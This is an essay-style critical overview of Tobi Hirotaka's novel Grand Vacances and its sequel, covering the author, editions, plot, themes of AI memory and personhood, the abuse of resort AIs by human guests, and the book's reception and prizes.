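# Tobi Hirotaka's Grand Vacances: AIs abandoned in a virtual resort

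## The novel, its author and the virtual resort

*Grand Vacances* (グラン・ヴァカンス) is a science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Tobi Hirotaka. The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa published it in 2002, and an English translation, *The Thousand Year Beach*, followed in 2018. Its characters are artificial intelligences who live in a virtual seaside town that once served human holidaymakers. No human has visited for more than a thousand years. On the day the story begins, a swarm of programs called Spiders starts to erase the town, and the rest of the book follows the few survivors through the night.

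### Tobi Hirotaka before 2002

Tobi is the author's family name, which comes first in Japanese. The English publisher writes it in capitals, as TOBI Hirotaka, to keep readers from mistaking it for a first name, and some English-language pages reverse the order. The biographical note on WHSmith's page for *The Thousand Year Beach* outlines his career. Tobi was born in 1960 in Shimane Prefecture, on the Sea of Japan coast of western Honshu. He studied at Shimane University and, while a student there, won the Sanseido SF Story Contest with "Polyphonic Illusion" (1981). From 1983 to 1992 he contributed short stories to *SF Magazine*, which Hayakawa publishes.

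He then stopped publishing for ten years. He returned in 2002, aged about forty-two, with his first full-length novel, *Grand Vacances*, published by the company whose magazine had printed his stories. His earlier fiction came back into print only in 2004, in *Kaleidoscape*, a collection of revised and new pieces.

### Editions and titles

The first edition came out in September 2002. Author Wars' entry for *グラン・ヴァカンス*, in an online bibliography of genre fiction, lists it as a 309-page hardcover. Hayakawa later moved the book into its pocket-sized paperback line, where it runs to 494 pages because the pages are smaller. CiNii's record for *グラン・ヴァカンス*, in a catalogue of Japanese academic libraries, describes a redesigned version of that paperback, in a fifth printing dated September 2018. The novel was thus still in print in Japan when English readers could first buy it, sixteen years after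 the first edition.

Haikasoru, the science fiction imprint of Viz Media, a San Francisco company best known for manga, published the English edition, translated by Matt Treyvaud. Viz's press release, carried by Anime News Network as *Viz Media's Haikasoru Science Fiction Imprint Releases Tobi Hirotaka's The Thousand Year Beach* (2018), set the paperback and e-book release for 19 June 2018. The printed book has 345 pages, according to the National Diet Library's record for *The thousand year beach*.

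The novel appears under several names because its Japanese title spells out the French for a long holiday in Japanese phonetic script. *Les grandes vacances* is what French schoolchildren call their summer break. The script records the sound of the words but not their silent letters, so anyone converting the title back into the Roman alphabet has to guess at the endings. *Grand Vacances*, *Grande Vacance* and *Grand Vacance* are all in use, and none exactly matches the French phrase. The singular French word *vacance* means a vacancy, which suits a resort with no guests.

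*The Thousand Year Beach* takes its title from the setting instead of translating the Japanese one. The thousand years are the time since the guests left, and the beach is the coast where the residents live. The Japanese paperback had already used the word "beach" in a further title, "Bit-sein beach", which CiNii records from the back of the title page. *Sein* is German for "being", so the phrase seems to mean a beach where existence is made of bits.

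*Grand Vacances* is the first volume of the series 廃園の天使, which Haikasoru renders as Angel of the Ruins. The subtitle WHSmith gives, "Angel of the Ruined Garden", is closer to the Japanese. The first two characters, 廃園, mean a ruined garden, and the word can also mean the closing down of a park or zoo. The angel is an unknown entity that enters the plot only late and at second hand. The second volume, *Ragged Girl* (2006), is a story collection and has no English edition. In *Party in the Sun* (2018), the reviewer James Davis Nicoll calls the first book a standalone novel. It can be read that way because the fight for the town begins and ends within it, though some of the larger questions stay open, including what the angel is.

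### The Costa del Número

The resort is a simulation called the Costa del Número, Spanish for "coast of the number". The name follows the pattern of real holiday coasts such as the Costa del Sol, and the Japanese name, 数値海岸, similarly means a coast of numerical values. The designers divided the resort into many separate destinations called Realms. The whole novel takes place in the Realm of Summer, where the season never changes. It is modelled on a harbour town in southern Europe, with hills behind it and a hotel at its mineral springs.

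The town is old-fashioned on purpose. Late in the book, an AI named Langoni describes the Realm as an attraction built on nostalgia for "a very low-tech era". SF in Translation's review, *The Thousand Year Beach by Tobi Hirotaka*, quotes this passage from the English edition. Guests whose own world could simulate whole towns and populations came to see a backwater. Langoni also gives a much darker account of what they wanted to do to the innocence they found there.

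The Realm's permanent residents are AIs designed to entertain these guests. Each has a personality, feelings and a remembered past, all written in advance to make the resident more interesting company. On entering, a guest took a role in a resident's life, such as father or brother, and the residents of that household treated the guest as family. Ian Casey, in a Goodreads review of *グラン・ヴァカンス* (2018), describes the arrangement as paying to inhabit an existing character and play that role for a time. Inside the simulation, a software agent that the novel calls an informational simulacrum stood in for the human.

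Guests entered the Realm of Summer as members of the residents' families. Unlike the staff of an ordinary resort, the residents had no end to their shift and no home away from the guests. The novel reveals that most guests used their place in the family to abuse the residents.

Part of the Realm's upkeep is automatic. Small repair programs, also called Spiders, move about the town fixing minor faults in the code, and a system named the ChronoManager regulates the residents' memories. The residents control neither, but they have the Glass Eyes, objects that turn up all over the Realm, each with its own character. A resident with the knack can use them to make small changes to the surroundings. The residents see them more as magical instruments than as tools, and for most of the book nobody in town knows where they came from.

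At some point the guests stopped coming. The residents call this the Grand Down. Nobody has ever explained it to them, and they have gone on with their lives, wondering where the guests went and whether any will return.

Tobi's residents know that they are AIs, that their town is a resort humans used to visit, and that the childhoods they remember never took place. The novel therefore lacks the twist common in stories about simulated people, in which one of them discovers that the world is fake. The residents know nothing about the world outside, including what became of the humans and whether anybody is still there. During the night, a few of them also learn that they had understood less than they thought about the purpose of their town.

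The publisher's copy for the English edition is more explicit. Simon & Schuster's page for *The Thousand Year Beach* places the story "in a posthuman virtual world sealed off from the ruins of Earth", which would tell readers the humans' fate before they start the book. The Japanese blurb states only that the visits ceased a thousand years ago and that the AIs remained behind, which is closer to what the residents themselves know. The English copy also promises a "war between the virtual and the real", a phrase that in Japanese describes the series as a whole. No human army appears in this first volume, and the Spiders and the AI who commands them are virtual, like the town they destroy.

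The figure of a thousand years also needs a qualification, which Nicoll gives in passing when he says the time has gone by "at least by the inhabitants' virtual clocks". A simulation can run faster or slower than the world outside it. If, to take an invented rate, the Realm ran a thousand times faster than the physical world, its thousand years would take one year outside. If it ran slower, more than a thousand years would have passed there. The figure therefore measures how long the residents have waited as they experience it, which matters most in a novel told from among them, but it does not date the Grand Down in human history.

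### The story in outline

The novel takes place over one summer day and the following night. Its main characters are Jules, a clever boy, and his older cousin Julie. Other residents include José, whose personality keeps the residents' tangled relations in balance; Yve, a woman with a gift for using the Glass Eyes; and triplet sisters who share that gift. The day starts normally, but then giant Spiders, grown from the pattern of the little repair programs, pour into the Realm and begin to eat the mountains, the buildings and the people. A small band of survivors, who are the residents best able to use the Glass Eyes, shuts itself into the Mineral Springs Hotel. Julie, Yve, the triplets and others use the Eyes and silk from dead Spiders to make a defensive web called the TrapNet. The Spiders overcome it before the residents who power it notice, and kill the defenders. Meanwhile, Langoni, the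 AI who sent the Spiders, tells José what the Realm was for and why he attacked it. He says that something known as the Angel is destroying the other Realms one after another, and that he has used this one to test a trap. By the end of the night he has what he needs from the TrapNet, and the life that the residents had kept up for a thousand years is over.

The book changes style several times, as its author intended. In an email interview with Paul Semel (2018), Tobi said that the novel "isn't much of a cyberpunk story at all", although readers might expect a virtual world in cyberpunk, the strand of science fiction about hackers, networks and urban decay. He compared the opening to a classic European film, the next part to a monster movie, and the fighting that follows to the supernatural battles of manga and anime, and said the story then becomes a lurid and serious drama.

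## The residents and their guests: invented memories and designed suffering

### Memories of events that never happened

The third chapter opens just after the Spiders arrive, but the narrator sets the attack aside to ask, "What does it mean to remember? What is a memory?" The next passage, which SF in Translation quotes, describes the pasts the resort's writers invented for the residents. The writers built each resident's personality from the same material, so a resident's temperament and the childhood that seems to explain it came from one script.

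The residents know that the events they remember never happened, but they still treasure the memories as their own and irreplaceable. The narrator then asks whether the events really never happened and, if they didn't, how the residents can remember them.

Somebody wrote the residents' memories as data, which explains where they came from but not what they are. In ordinary speech, people can remember only what happened, and if the event never occurred, they only seemed to remember it. By that rule the residents have no childhood memories, only vivid impressions of a childhood. Yet these impressions shape a resident's life as memories shape a human one, making one neighbour dear and another hard to forgive.

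In a 2020 Goodreads review, Maria Laufmaschinemeister notes that the novel departs from science fiction's usual treatment of artificial memories. The genre tends to present them as a deceit and build its plots around recovering authentic ones. In Tobi's town, artificial memories determine how people relate to each other, and the reviewer doubts that "fake" is the right word for them. The reviewer also notes that the residents cherish their written memories and suppress the ones they have lived through. The book later shows why, since a resident who searched for an authentic past, as the hero of such a story usually does, would find memories of the guests.

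The guests' own memories of the resort were also strange, though the first volume does not fully show this. Tobi explains the technology in *Ragged Girl*, and *New Spaces for Old Motifs* (Taillandier, 2018), an article on Japanese cyberpunk, describes how it worked. A device in each customer's brain recorded the customer's emotional responses over a year. The recording was used to build a lighter version of the customer's consciousness, called the informational simulacrum, which visited the resort alone. Afterwards customers loaded their copies' experiences into their own brains, gaining memories of a holiday they had never physically taken, and the copies were destroyed. The parallel with the residents is incomplete, since the copies had at least lived through the events. But customers paid for these memories, so they cannot have thought a memory worthless just because it arrived ready-made.

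### The Clements and José

During the night of the attack, a few of the main characters learn that the residents' memories follow a template, the history of a family called the Clements, who supposedly founded the Realm of Summer. The designers invented the Clements too, as a family whose members abused one another, and then modelled the residents' relationships on theirs.

Each resident had thought of their treasured memories as theirs alone, but the memories turn out to be variations on a single unhappy story. The residents' suffering therefore began before any guest arrived. A resident may still ache over a cruelty that never happened, because a writer decided that the pain would make the character more interesting. The guests then added real cruelties.

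The template probably also had a practical use. A customer who bought the part of a father would have entered a household whose members already remembered being hurt at home, so he could begin at once. In a 2013 *SF Magazine* essay that Taillandier summarises, the critic Yokomichi Hitoshi stresses that the father in this novel is an open role, which the designers left vacant for customers. He connects the vacancy with God, and sees the guests' relation to the virtual world as a version of the creator's relation to the created one. The vacancy also affects the plot, because when the guests stopped coming, they left households with a father's role that nobody could fill.

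José's balancing personality keeps the town together even though its designers wrote the residents to hurt each other. The designers left memory to an automatic system but relied on a character to keep the peace, so whatever José feels for his neighbours also helps the town function. Human families often have a peacekeeper too, and nobody thinks less of that person's feelings because the household depends on them. But the designers gave José his personality for this purpose, which no parent does with a child.

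### What the guests came for

Langoni explains the purpose of the Realm to José. He says the nostalgia that drew the guests came with "the sadistic urge to crush that innocence underfoot". The guests arrived giddy with anticipation, he says, because they could overrun the village and would never have to answer for what they did there.

The second appetite depended on the first, because a guest could not violate the innocence of a character who had none, or betray one who had never learned to trust. On this account, the residents' affection for their invented childhoods was part of what the resort sold, and the writers gave them things to love so that guests could damage those things.

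Family roles gave guests the opportunity to abuse the residents. According to Taillandier, customers could buy any open role regardless of their age, race or gender. The sequel gives an example from the childhood of Langoni, who comes from another Realm: his father was a very expensive role, and the customer who played it was a woman. A father has authority over his children and free run of the house, and the rest of the town has little reason to wonder what he does there. The residents had no grounds for turning him away, since he belonged there according to their scripts. Guests abused the residents psychologically, physically and sexually, including those designed as children.

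Langoni is not an impartial witness, because he is destroying the Realm while he describes it, but the sequel supports his account. One of its stories, "The Magician", includes an interview with an activist who calls herself Giovanna d'Arc and regards the Costa del Número as the most atrocious attraction in human history. She organised watch groups and shelters for the AIs inside the Realms and got several Realms closed. Her opponents replied that she was infringing the copyright in a creative work. Their reply shows that the human world regarded the residents as parts of that work, and believed that only its owner had a right to complain.

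D'Arc also attacked the anonymity that protected the guests from blame. She recovered the online histories of tens of thousands of users and published the names of those who had done the worst. This destroyed customers' trust in the service. The damage suggests that many knew their conduct was wrong, since otherwise exposure would have mattered little to them.

In Yokomichi's theory, nostalgia and cruelty go together because nobody chooses their own beginning. People enter a scene that others have already set, and long for an origin that never existed. They attach this longing to an imagined time of purity, then come to want to crush it. This is speculative as psychology, and plenty of people feel nostalgic without wanting to hurt anyone. But as a reading of the Realm of Summer, it explains why the customers wanted a pretty harbour town, which simple sadism does not, since sadists could have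 indulged themselves anywhere.

### Whether the residents are persons

Whether the guests wronged anybody depends on whether the residents are persons, meaning beings who have experiences of their own and whom others can mistreat. Tobi gives a good deal of evidence that they are. The residents are attached to their memories and to each other. They are afraid of the Spiders, and the survivors band together to defend the town. They avoid thinking about what the guests did to them, as people do with things that shame them. They have kept up their lives for a thousand years with nobody watching. Nicoll describes them as free during that time to enjoy themselves without the complications that humans would inflict, which implies that they are capable of enjoyment.

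A skeptic could answer that every one of these traits was good for business. Fear is the clearest case. In *Ragged Girl*, the operators of the Costa del Número put out to tender the job of inducing fear in the resort's AIs. A programmer, Gauri Mithari, develops a method that transplants into them the dread from a horrifying experience she recently had. She grasps the cruelty of what she was trying to do only after a rival's very similar method wins the contract.

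The fear could still be real even though it was designed. Breeders gave sheepdogs their devotion to work, and the dogs are no less devoted for it. If anything, Gauri's method suggests that the fear was real. She could have scripted screaming and trembling if she had only wanted the AIs to appear afraid. Instead, she started from a dread that somebody had felt, and her horror afterwards makes sense only if she believes that the AIs would have felt it too.

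A stronger argument for doubt is that the residents' behaviour is poor evidence of feeling. The resort sold convincing company, so its designers would have made the residents behave convincingly whether or not they could feel anything. Their perseverance after the guests left is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a program runs until something stops it. In a 2018 Goodreads review, Tim Nowotny complains that the characters' long lives have made them immobile and that everything in the town seems to run in loops. Nowotny is criticising the storytelling, but a sceptic about the residents could use the same point, since Jules is still a boy after a thousand years.

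Some of what the residents do is evidence against the claim that they are nothing but a performance for guests. The Glass Eyes appeared only after the guests had gone, as Taillandier notes, so no writer can have scripted the residents' skill with them for a customer's benefit. The residents found the objects, discovered what they could do and learned to use them. Laufmaschinemeister's review also describes a struggle between the AIs' programmed behaviour and emotions that the programming suppresses. A designer who wanted only the appearance of feeling would not have needed to suppress feelings that did not suit the script. Neither point would convince a determined sceptic about machine consciousness, who can treat learning and inner conflict as feats of engineering.

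The novel takes the residents' capacity to suffer as given and explores what follows from it, leaving little room for scepticism. In life, people have to infer each other's feelings from outward signs, but a narrator can report them directly, and Tobi's narrator reports that the residents knew, cherished and wondered. Tobi also shows almost nothing of the human world in this first volume, so no character argues the customers' side.

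Tobi makes the argument in the sequel instead. In "The Magician" the resort's AIs count both as artistic creations and as "Human-compatible beings", a phrase that implies they have human-like minds but keeps humans as the standard. D'Arc reverses it and says that the humans of the physical world are AI-compatible. Her reason is personal, since a rare condition would have dissolved her sense of self if an implant had not taken over holding her mind together, and her consciousness therefore runs partly on the same technology as the simulacra. In the collection's title story another narrator, herself a simulacrum, defines personality as the product of a person's initial conditions and the information that later arrives through the senses. By that definition, the residents differ from humans mainly in that authors wrote their initial conditions. Yokomichi goes further and takes Tobi's central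 subject to be that humans, too, are "written beings".

The definition is attractive, but it overlooks their authors' purpose, which is what makes the residents' case so bad. Heredity and upbringing also shape a child without its consent, but not so that paying strangers can enjoy hurting it. D'Arc's last act also suggests how little her arguments had achieved. She and a few dozen supporters with the same condition sent their minds permanently into chosen AIs, leaving their bodies in a coma, so that anyone who shut down the resort would be killing humans. Having humans among them made the residents safer, because their own claim to life had evidently not been enough to protect them.

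### The reader's part in it

In the interview with Semel, Tobi also said that the novel's conclusion raises "the ethical issue of consuming exploitative entertainment" and the question of how someone can survive mentally in a closed and abusive place. The residents, who cannot leave, survive by holding on to childhoods that never happened, keeping the guests out of mind and depending on José for their equilibrium. The ethical issue concerns the guests, and Tobi's phrase is broad enough to include the people who buy his book.

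Nakamata Akio made that connection in his afterword to the Japanese paperback. According to Taillandier, he argues that Tobi has rebuilt the relation between reader and book as the relation between guests and AIs. The reader grows hungry for more brutal episodes and feels guilty about enjoying them from a safe distance. Nakamata then asks whether the reader is the one carrying out the cruelty. A character in *Ragged Girl* has the same thought after reading *The Collector*, John Fowles's 1963 novel about a man who kidnaps a young woman named Miranda and holds her captive until she dies. The character reasons that Miranda was only print until a reader lent her a brain and a body's sensations to run on, so anyone who reads to the end has brought her to life and killed her.

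Readers of the novel are not literally doing what the resort's guests did. A reader who imagines Miranda's terror may feel something, but there is no second person in the reader's head who feels it as well, whereas a guest of the Costa del Número dealt with somebody who did. The guest also chose what to do, while a reader can only go on or close the book. The comparison is still uncomfortable because readers defend themselves by saying that the characters are not real, and the guests could have said the same. One Goodreads reviewer, James, complained in 2018 that constant reminders that the characters are AIs, with no human contact for a thousand years, kept readers from engaging with the story. That is a harmless response to a novel, but within the story the same indifference to anyone who is not human kept the resort in business.

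The writer is at least as open to this criticism as the reader. In his afterword, which Taillandier quotes, Tobi says he tried to make the book "as creative, cruel and beautiful as possible". This is uncomfortably close to Langoni's description of the resort, and Tobi did the job of its scriptwriters by writing both the idyll and the torment. Dusty Aquarium, a Goodreads reviewer, objected in 2025 that the author spends half the book on the characters' idyllic life and the other half making them suffer, without saying anything meaningful through it. Lenni, in *Lenni Reviews*, sees more purpose in the book, crediting the characters with personality and depth and saying it prompts thought about what human users force AIs to do. But a scene of abuse can still work as entertainment when the author's intentions are serious, and Tobi's remark to Semel reads more like an admission of this problem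 than a defence.

Nakamata answers his own question by saying that the AIs' painful fate stays with the reader as memories both sweet and hurtful. These are memories of things that never happened, which somebody wrote to hold a customer's interest.

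## The night of the Spiders: how the Realm is destroyed and why

### The attack and the retreat to the hotel

Langoni first appears deep inside the ChronoManager, the system that regulates the residents' memories, and then sets the Spiders in motion. Like the residents, he is an AI, but Taillandier notes that he seems able to travel between Realms and tamper with the program that runs the resort. The residents can do neither, so they cannot stop him when he uses the town's own maintenance to destroy it.

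The repair Spiders had always mended small faults in the Realm's code. Langoni's versions keep the same pattern but destroy the code instead of mending it. Some are giants, others are almost too small to see, and SF in Translation mentions some that consist only of legs. They eat both hills and people, since both are data in the same simulation. The publisher's announcement, which appeared on SciFi Japan as *VIZ Media To Debut Acclaimed Sci-Fi Novel*, describes them as "reducing the town to nothing". This is almost literally true, because even the ground is part of the program and the Spiders can remove it, whereas an attack on a physical town would leave rubble and bare ground.

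The announcement also calls the residents' last stand a "final, hopeless battle", so English readers could guess the outcome before opening the book. They still had to read it to learn why anyone would attack a holiday town that had had no guests for a thousand years.

The survivors shut themselves into the Mineral Springs Hotel. SF in Translation compares them to the old women in Sato Yuya's novel *Dendera*, who band together on a mountain to fight off a hungry bear. The reviewer also notes that the residents who reach the hotel just happen to be the ones best equipped to use the Glass Eyes. This looks less like a plot convenience once Langoni explains his plan, which needs skilled users gathered in one place.

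### How the TrapNet works and why it fails

The Glass Eyes are gems. Tobi writes their name 硝視体, replacing the middle character of 硝子体, the Japanese word for the clear jelly in the eyeball, with the character for "sight". Each Eye makes only small changes, so Eyes used separately are no defence against creatures that eat mountains.

Jules designs a large web, the TrapNet, that joins the Eyes together with silk harvested from Spiders the residents have destroyed. Julie, Yve, the triplet sisters and others use their skill with the Eyes to build it and keep it running. According to Taillandier, the active network generates a second layer of virtual space that works as a firewall, a barrier that controls what can pass between parts of a computer system.

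The Spiders soon overcome the net, and the residents who power it realise this only when it is too late to save themselves. The net's design may explain the delay. If the residents follow the fighting through the net, they also depend on it to know whether it is holding, and an enemy who controls it can keep them believing that it is. They have also built it with silk from Langoni's creatures, so he has supplied part of their defence.

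Langoni uses the attack to get the residents to build the TrapNet. They think it is a weapon against the Spiders, but he intends it as the first stage of a different trap.

### What destruction means for a resident

The Spiders kill the residents by pulling them apart, although a program can be deleted by removing its data, without it having to register anything. The narrator follows the death of each defender or group of defenders in turn. A human body treated this way would soon fail, ending the pain, but a simulated body doesn't have to fail, so the residents' suffering has no natural end. In a 2018 Goodreads review, Ian Casey observes that the virtual setting lets Tobi write fantastical body horror without using the supernatural.

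SF in Translation puts the word "killed" in quotation marks, perhaps because the victims are software. Someone could in principle restore a program from a stored copy, and characters in the second book duplicate minds. But a copy of Yve from the morning of the attack would not have lived through the night, and restoring it would not change what happened to the Yve who worked the net.

Langoni needs the residents to suffer. He wants to "weave AIs and Eyes into a pure aggregate of pain", in Taillandier's translation from the novel. The TrapNet has already connected the residents to the Eyes when the Spiders break through, and he will use the combined mass to build his new trap.

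Taillandier's reading of the series suggests a reason, more thematic than technical, why the trap is made of pain. In both books, pain is how characters know where they end and other people begin. Anna Kaski, a character in *Ragged Girl*, remembers pressing the point of a compass to her cheek as a bullied child, and calls the area that hurts "the outline of my identity". If pain is the firmest part of a mind, a trap that has to hold something very powerful might well need it.

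### Langoni's justification

Langoni intends the trap for the Angel, which he says is destroying the other Realms one by one. He does not know who or what it is. SF in Translation describes a single Angel, while Taillandier describes a class of destructive entities called Angels, so their number is uncertain. Langoni uses the residents of the Realm of Summer to test whether such a trap can be made, in the hope of saving the rest of the Costa del Número.

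In a 2020 Goodreads review, a reader named Hannah writes that someone comes along "to pick up where the humans left off". For the residents, Langoni is much like the guests. He too needs them to suffer, though he uses their suffering as building material rather than entertainment, and he doesn't ask their permission either. The guests did leave them alive, however, if only because they wanted to come back to them.

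In Langoni's favour, he has a purpose beyond his own pleasure. If the Angel is real and will eventually reach every Realm, the town's residents were going to die anyway, and their deaths may now protect far more AIs. Doing nothing would also harm AIs, in places that don't appear in the novel. Langoni also tells José the truth about the Realm, which nobody had done before.

The uncertain benefit weakens the argument from numbers. Langoni is running a trial, so its success would show only that he can build the trap. He cannot know whether the trap will hold something he does not understand. Readers of the first book also have little evidence besides his word that the danger exists.

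A more serious objection is that Langoni needs the residents to suffer. A commander who bombs a bridge, knowing that people live beside it, can still hope they get away, but a resident who escaped or died without feeling anything would be of no use to Langoni. He could have told the residents about the Angel and asked for their help. They would probably have refused to be tortured, but they had just shown that they could invent a defence in a single night, and he gave them no chance to invent another.

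One story in *Ragged Girl*, "Lord of the Spinners", makes him easier to understand but doesn't excuse what he does. In it, he is the future king of the Realm of the Omni-tree. The woman who plays his father, who always appears with her lips sealed, gives the boy a blank AI in the shape of a spider. It contains a tutorial and a set of the tools that administrators use to run the resort. The contents seem to him like smuggled gun parts wrapped as a present. The gift partly explains how he can later commandeer another Realm's repair system.

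The Grand Down cuts her off before Langoni can show her what he has achieved. He becomes obsessed with her and rebuilds her from the traces she left on objects in the Realm. Then he discovers that she had sealed her lips to hold back a desire to sink her teeth into the world and tear it apart. The desire passes into the spider, which goes out of control and eventually gives birth to a hybrid creature that escapes as the Omni-tree nears destruction. Taillandier does not identify this creature as an Angel. If it is one, or the ancestor of one, Langoni is sacrificing the Realm of Summer to contain a disaster he helped start.

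Taillandier argues that Langoni repeats the only form of love his father showed him, which consisted of domination, manipulation and a wish to destroy. On this reading, Langoni is himself a victim of a guest, and he treats other AIs the way a human taught him to.

### What the ending leaves open

Taillandier calls the destruction of the Realm "almost entire", so a remnant is left at the end, but too little for the old life to resume. The defenders who powered the TrapNet are dead. Langoni has his result, but the larger contest with the Angel has not begun. The novel leaves open whether his trap will work and what the Angel is.

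In a 2019 Goodreads review, Nicholas Ackerman finds it hard to say whether Langoni's villainous acts make him a villain, and thinks the book leaves open two very different continuations. The collection *Ragged Girl* follows neither. "The Summer Glass Eyes", which Tobi wrote as a teaser for the novel, describes an ordinary day in the town before the attack. "Lord of the Spinners" goes back to Langoni's youth. The other three stories, "Ragged Girl", "Closet" and "The Magician", take place mostly in the human world, before the guests stopped coming.

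### Where the Glass Eyes came from

In the first book, Langoni answers some of the residents' questions about the guests. He says that when the humans stopped coming, the informational simulacra that stood in for them were destroyed all at once, which produced the Glass Eyes. The novel's closing pages suggest that tiny shreds of the simulacra drifted like sand on wind and water to the sea beside the town and settled into beds of "whispering sands", where the Eyes formed. Taillandier traces the image to "Driftglass", a 1967 story by the American writer Samuel R. Delany, whose title refers to broken glass that the sea has worn smooth.

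The mechanism comes from the second book. Visitors to the Costa del Número had no sense organs. The resort computed every sensation in the virtual space itself, in units called sensory pixels, and a simulacrum took in data from the pixels around it and processed the data into experience. Each shred seems to have kept some of this power to process information, and so can alter the pixels. An Eye can therefore change the Realm because it is made of shreds that once perceived the Realm. Each Eye's individual character is presumably a remnant of personality.

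On the night of the attack, the residents thus defend themselves with their most treasured tools, which are the remains of the agents through which human guests had abused them. Langoni's "aggregate of pain" then binds the AIs and these scraps of simulacra together without either having any say.

### Simulacra and their originals in *Ragged Girl*

The Japanese term for the simulacra, 情報的似姿, contains a word that Bible translators use for the image of God in which humans were made. The simulacra are images of their customers, and the second book is largely about what such an image owes its original and what it can feel.

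The technology begins with thalamic cards, implants in the part of the brain that relays sensory signals to the cortex. A card lets its owner feel things that are not physically there. Full immersion needed more, but no one could code everything that makes up a human being, so a researcher, Professor Drahos, settled for lighter copies called simulacra.

In the title story the narrator, Anna, belongs to Drahos's team. She grows fascinated with Agata Kei, a woman who remembers every sensation her body has ever had and stores each one as pain. At the end Anna discovers that she is a simulacrum. Agata copied the human Anna during an encounter in augmented reality, and the copy has been living in a world that Agata's memory preserves. The discovery delights her, which suggests that a simulacrum's interests can diverge from its original's as soon as it has a life of its own.

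In "Closet", the human Anna could keep her worst desires under some control, but her copy acts on them and spreads from mind to mind like a computer virus. Gauri Mithari bases her method for inducing fear on a horrifying encounter with this copy, which she barely gets out of her own implant. When the rival method wins the contract, she concludes that the copy has entered the Costa del Número on its own. If she is right, the terror the residents are able to feel on the night of the Spiders may originate with Anna, a damaged human being.

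The same story contains the best evidence that simulacra suffer. Gauri's partner Kyle, another of Drahos's original team, killed himself by loading the deaths of 500 simulacra into his brain at once. Operators normally shredded a simulacrum after its customer had retrieved the experience, so the customer remembered the holiday but not the shredding. The simulacra probably felt the pain of these deaths themselves, although a sceptic could argue that it began only when a human brain received the data. Customers were paying for experiences that their copies had already had, and it would be odd if the copies felt the sunshine and the swimming but not their own deaths.

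"The Magician" describes this fate as its hero, Leoš, experiences it. Leoš is a simulacrum visiting a Realm called Známka, where an old man named Kopecký shows him how the resort works. Kopecký knows that the Grand Down is coming and leaves Leoš to die in it. The story ends as Leoš's mind breaks up.

### Why the visits stopped

The other half of "The Magician", the interview with the activist Giovanna d'Arc, recounts the events that led to the Grand Down. D'Arc wanted to seal the whole resort against humans while keeping its AIs alive. She damaged the business by exposing abusers, but the owners might switch off a resort without customers. Her permanent move into its AIs made that hard to justify. Her campaign helps explain why the guests vanished and why the residents' world kept running without them.

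Her methods also had victims, since closing a Realm immediately shredded every simulacrum visiting it. Some of them had presumably been hurting residents, but they too could suffer, and they had not chosen to be made. D'Arc, like Langoni, accepted the destruction of some artificial minds to protect others. Unlike him, she did not need her victims' pain, and she gave up her own waking life for the cause. The story's narrator suspects that she secretly wanted the perfectly regulated mind that the resort could give her, though he grants that her act was also humanitarian. She left a manifesto titled "Don't Forget to Put Flowers on the Grave of Desires".

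## How the book was received in Japan and abroad

### A ranking and a nomination

*Grand Vacances* took second place in *SF Magazine*'s Best SF of 2002, a yearly poll of critics, authors and others working in the field. Viz's press release, as SciFi Japan carried it, calls this "Second Prize", which makes it sound like an award.

Many of the voters must have already known Tobi's work from his early stories in the magazine, whose owner, Hayakawa, also published the novel. The result is therefore good evidence that specialists admired the book, but it shows little about how many people read it.

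The novel was also nominated for the Nihon SF Taisho, the grand prize of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. The novelists Komatsu Sakyo and Tsutsui Yasutaka helped set up the prize in 1980 as a Japanese counterpart to the Nebula, which American science fiction writers award. A jury chooses the winner, which doesn't have to be a novel. The giant-monster film *Gamera 2* won in 1996, and the television anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion* shared the prize a year later.

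Author Wars lists the nomination without a year. The book was published in September 2002, so it could have been nominated for either the 2002 prize, which Furukawa Hideo's *Arabia no yoru no shuzoku* and Makino Osamu's *Kugutsukō* shared, or the 2003 prize, which Ubukata Tow's *Mardock Scramble* won.

### Japanese critics on the cruelty

Tobi makes clear in his afterword that the book's cruelty is deliberate, but readers who find it excessive may still be right.

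The critics Nakamata Akio and Yokomichi Hitoshi both interpret the novel's cruelty, Nakamata as a charge against the reader and Yokomichi as the other side of nostalgia. For both, the violence expresses the book's ideas, so a gentler version would have been a different and lesser novel.

Both critics, however, were writing for the novel's publisher, Hayakawa. Nakamata's essay is printed in the back of the paperback, where a hostile review would be very unusual, and Yokomichi's appeared in Hayakawa's *SF Magazine*. Yokomichi also had an advantage over the first reviewers, because by 2013 he could read the novel together with *Ragged Girl*.

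### Later prizes and the missing third volume

Tobi has won most of the main Japanese science fiction prizes, but none for *Grand Vacances*. English publicity tends to group his honours together, so the table lists them by work. Members of Japan's annual science fiction convention vote on the Seiun Awards, so these reflect the taste of fans more than that of fellow writers.

| Year | Honour | Work |
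|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *SF Magazine* Best SF, second place | *Grand Vacances* |
| Year not given | Nihon SF Taisho, nomination | *Grand Vacances* |
| 2004 | *SF Magazine* Best SF, first place | *Kaleidoscape* |
| 2005 | Nihon SF Taisho | *Kaleidoscape* |
| 2005 | Seiun Award, short story | "Shapesphere" |
| 2006 | Sense of Gender Award | *Ragged Girl* |
| Year not given | Nihon SF Taisho, nomination | *Ragged Girl* |
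| 2010 | Seiun Award, short story | "Autogenic Dreaming" |
| 2015 | Seiun Award, short story | "Sea Fingers" |
| 2017 | Nihon SF Taisho | *Jisei no yume* |
| 2019 | Seiun Award, novel | *Reigōkin* |

"Shapesphere" is a story in *Kaleidoscape*, and both have the same Japanese title, 象られた力, so two of the 2005 honours went to overlapping work. "Autogenic Dreaming" is likewise the title story of *Jisei no yume*, the collection that won the main Taisho prize in 2017. Tobi shared that prize with Ogawa Satoshi and became the first person to win it twice.

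*Kaleidoscape* came out only two years after *Grand Vacances* and did better in both the ranking and the Taisho. The earlier novel probably helped by reminding voters who Tobi was, although the prize records don't prove this.

The series' only award went to its second volume, *Ragged Girl*, which received the Sense of Gender Award for 2006 from the Japanese Association for Gender Fantasy & Science Fiction. The stories give a jury interested in gender plenty to discuss, including the woman who plays Langoni's father. Author Wars also lists a Taisho nomination for the collection, again without a year.

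Recent praise in Japan has gone to Tobi's other books. The webzine Anima Solaris calls his 2024 story collection *Shiotsuki* his masterpiece and "a quintessential work for any SF library". This praise comes from a publication close to Tobi's circle. The same issue commemorates Ishitobi Takumi, a science fiction writer also from Shimane, who founded a local convention that Tobi has belonged to from the start.

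The third volume of Angel of the Ruins is titled 空の園丁 (roughly "The Gardener of the Sky"), but in 2026, twenty years after *Ragged Girl*, it is still not on the list of Tobi's books. Japanese readers who want to know what the Angel is have been waiting since 2002. Since *Ragged Girl*, Tobi has published two story collections, a long novel, a volume of essays and early stories, and another book of essays.

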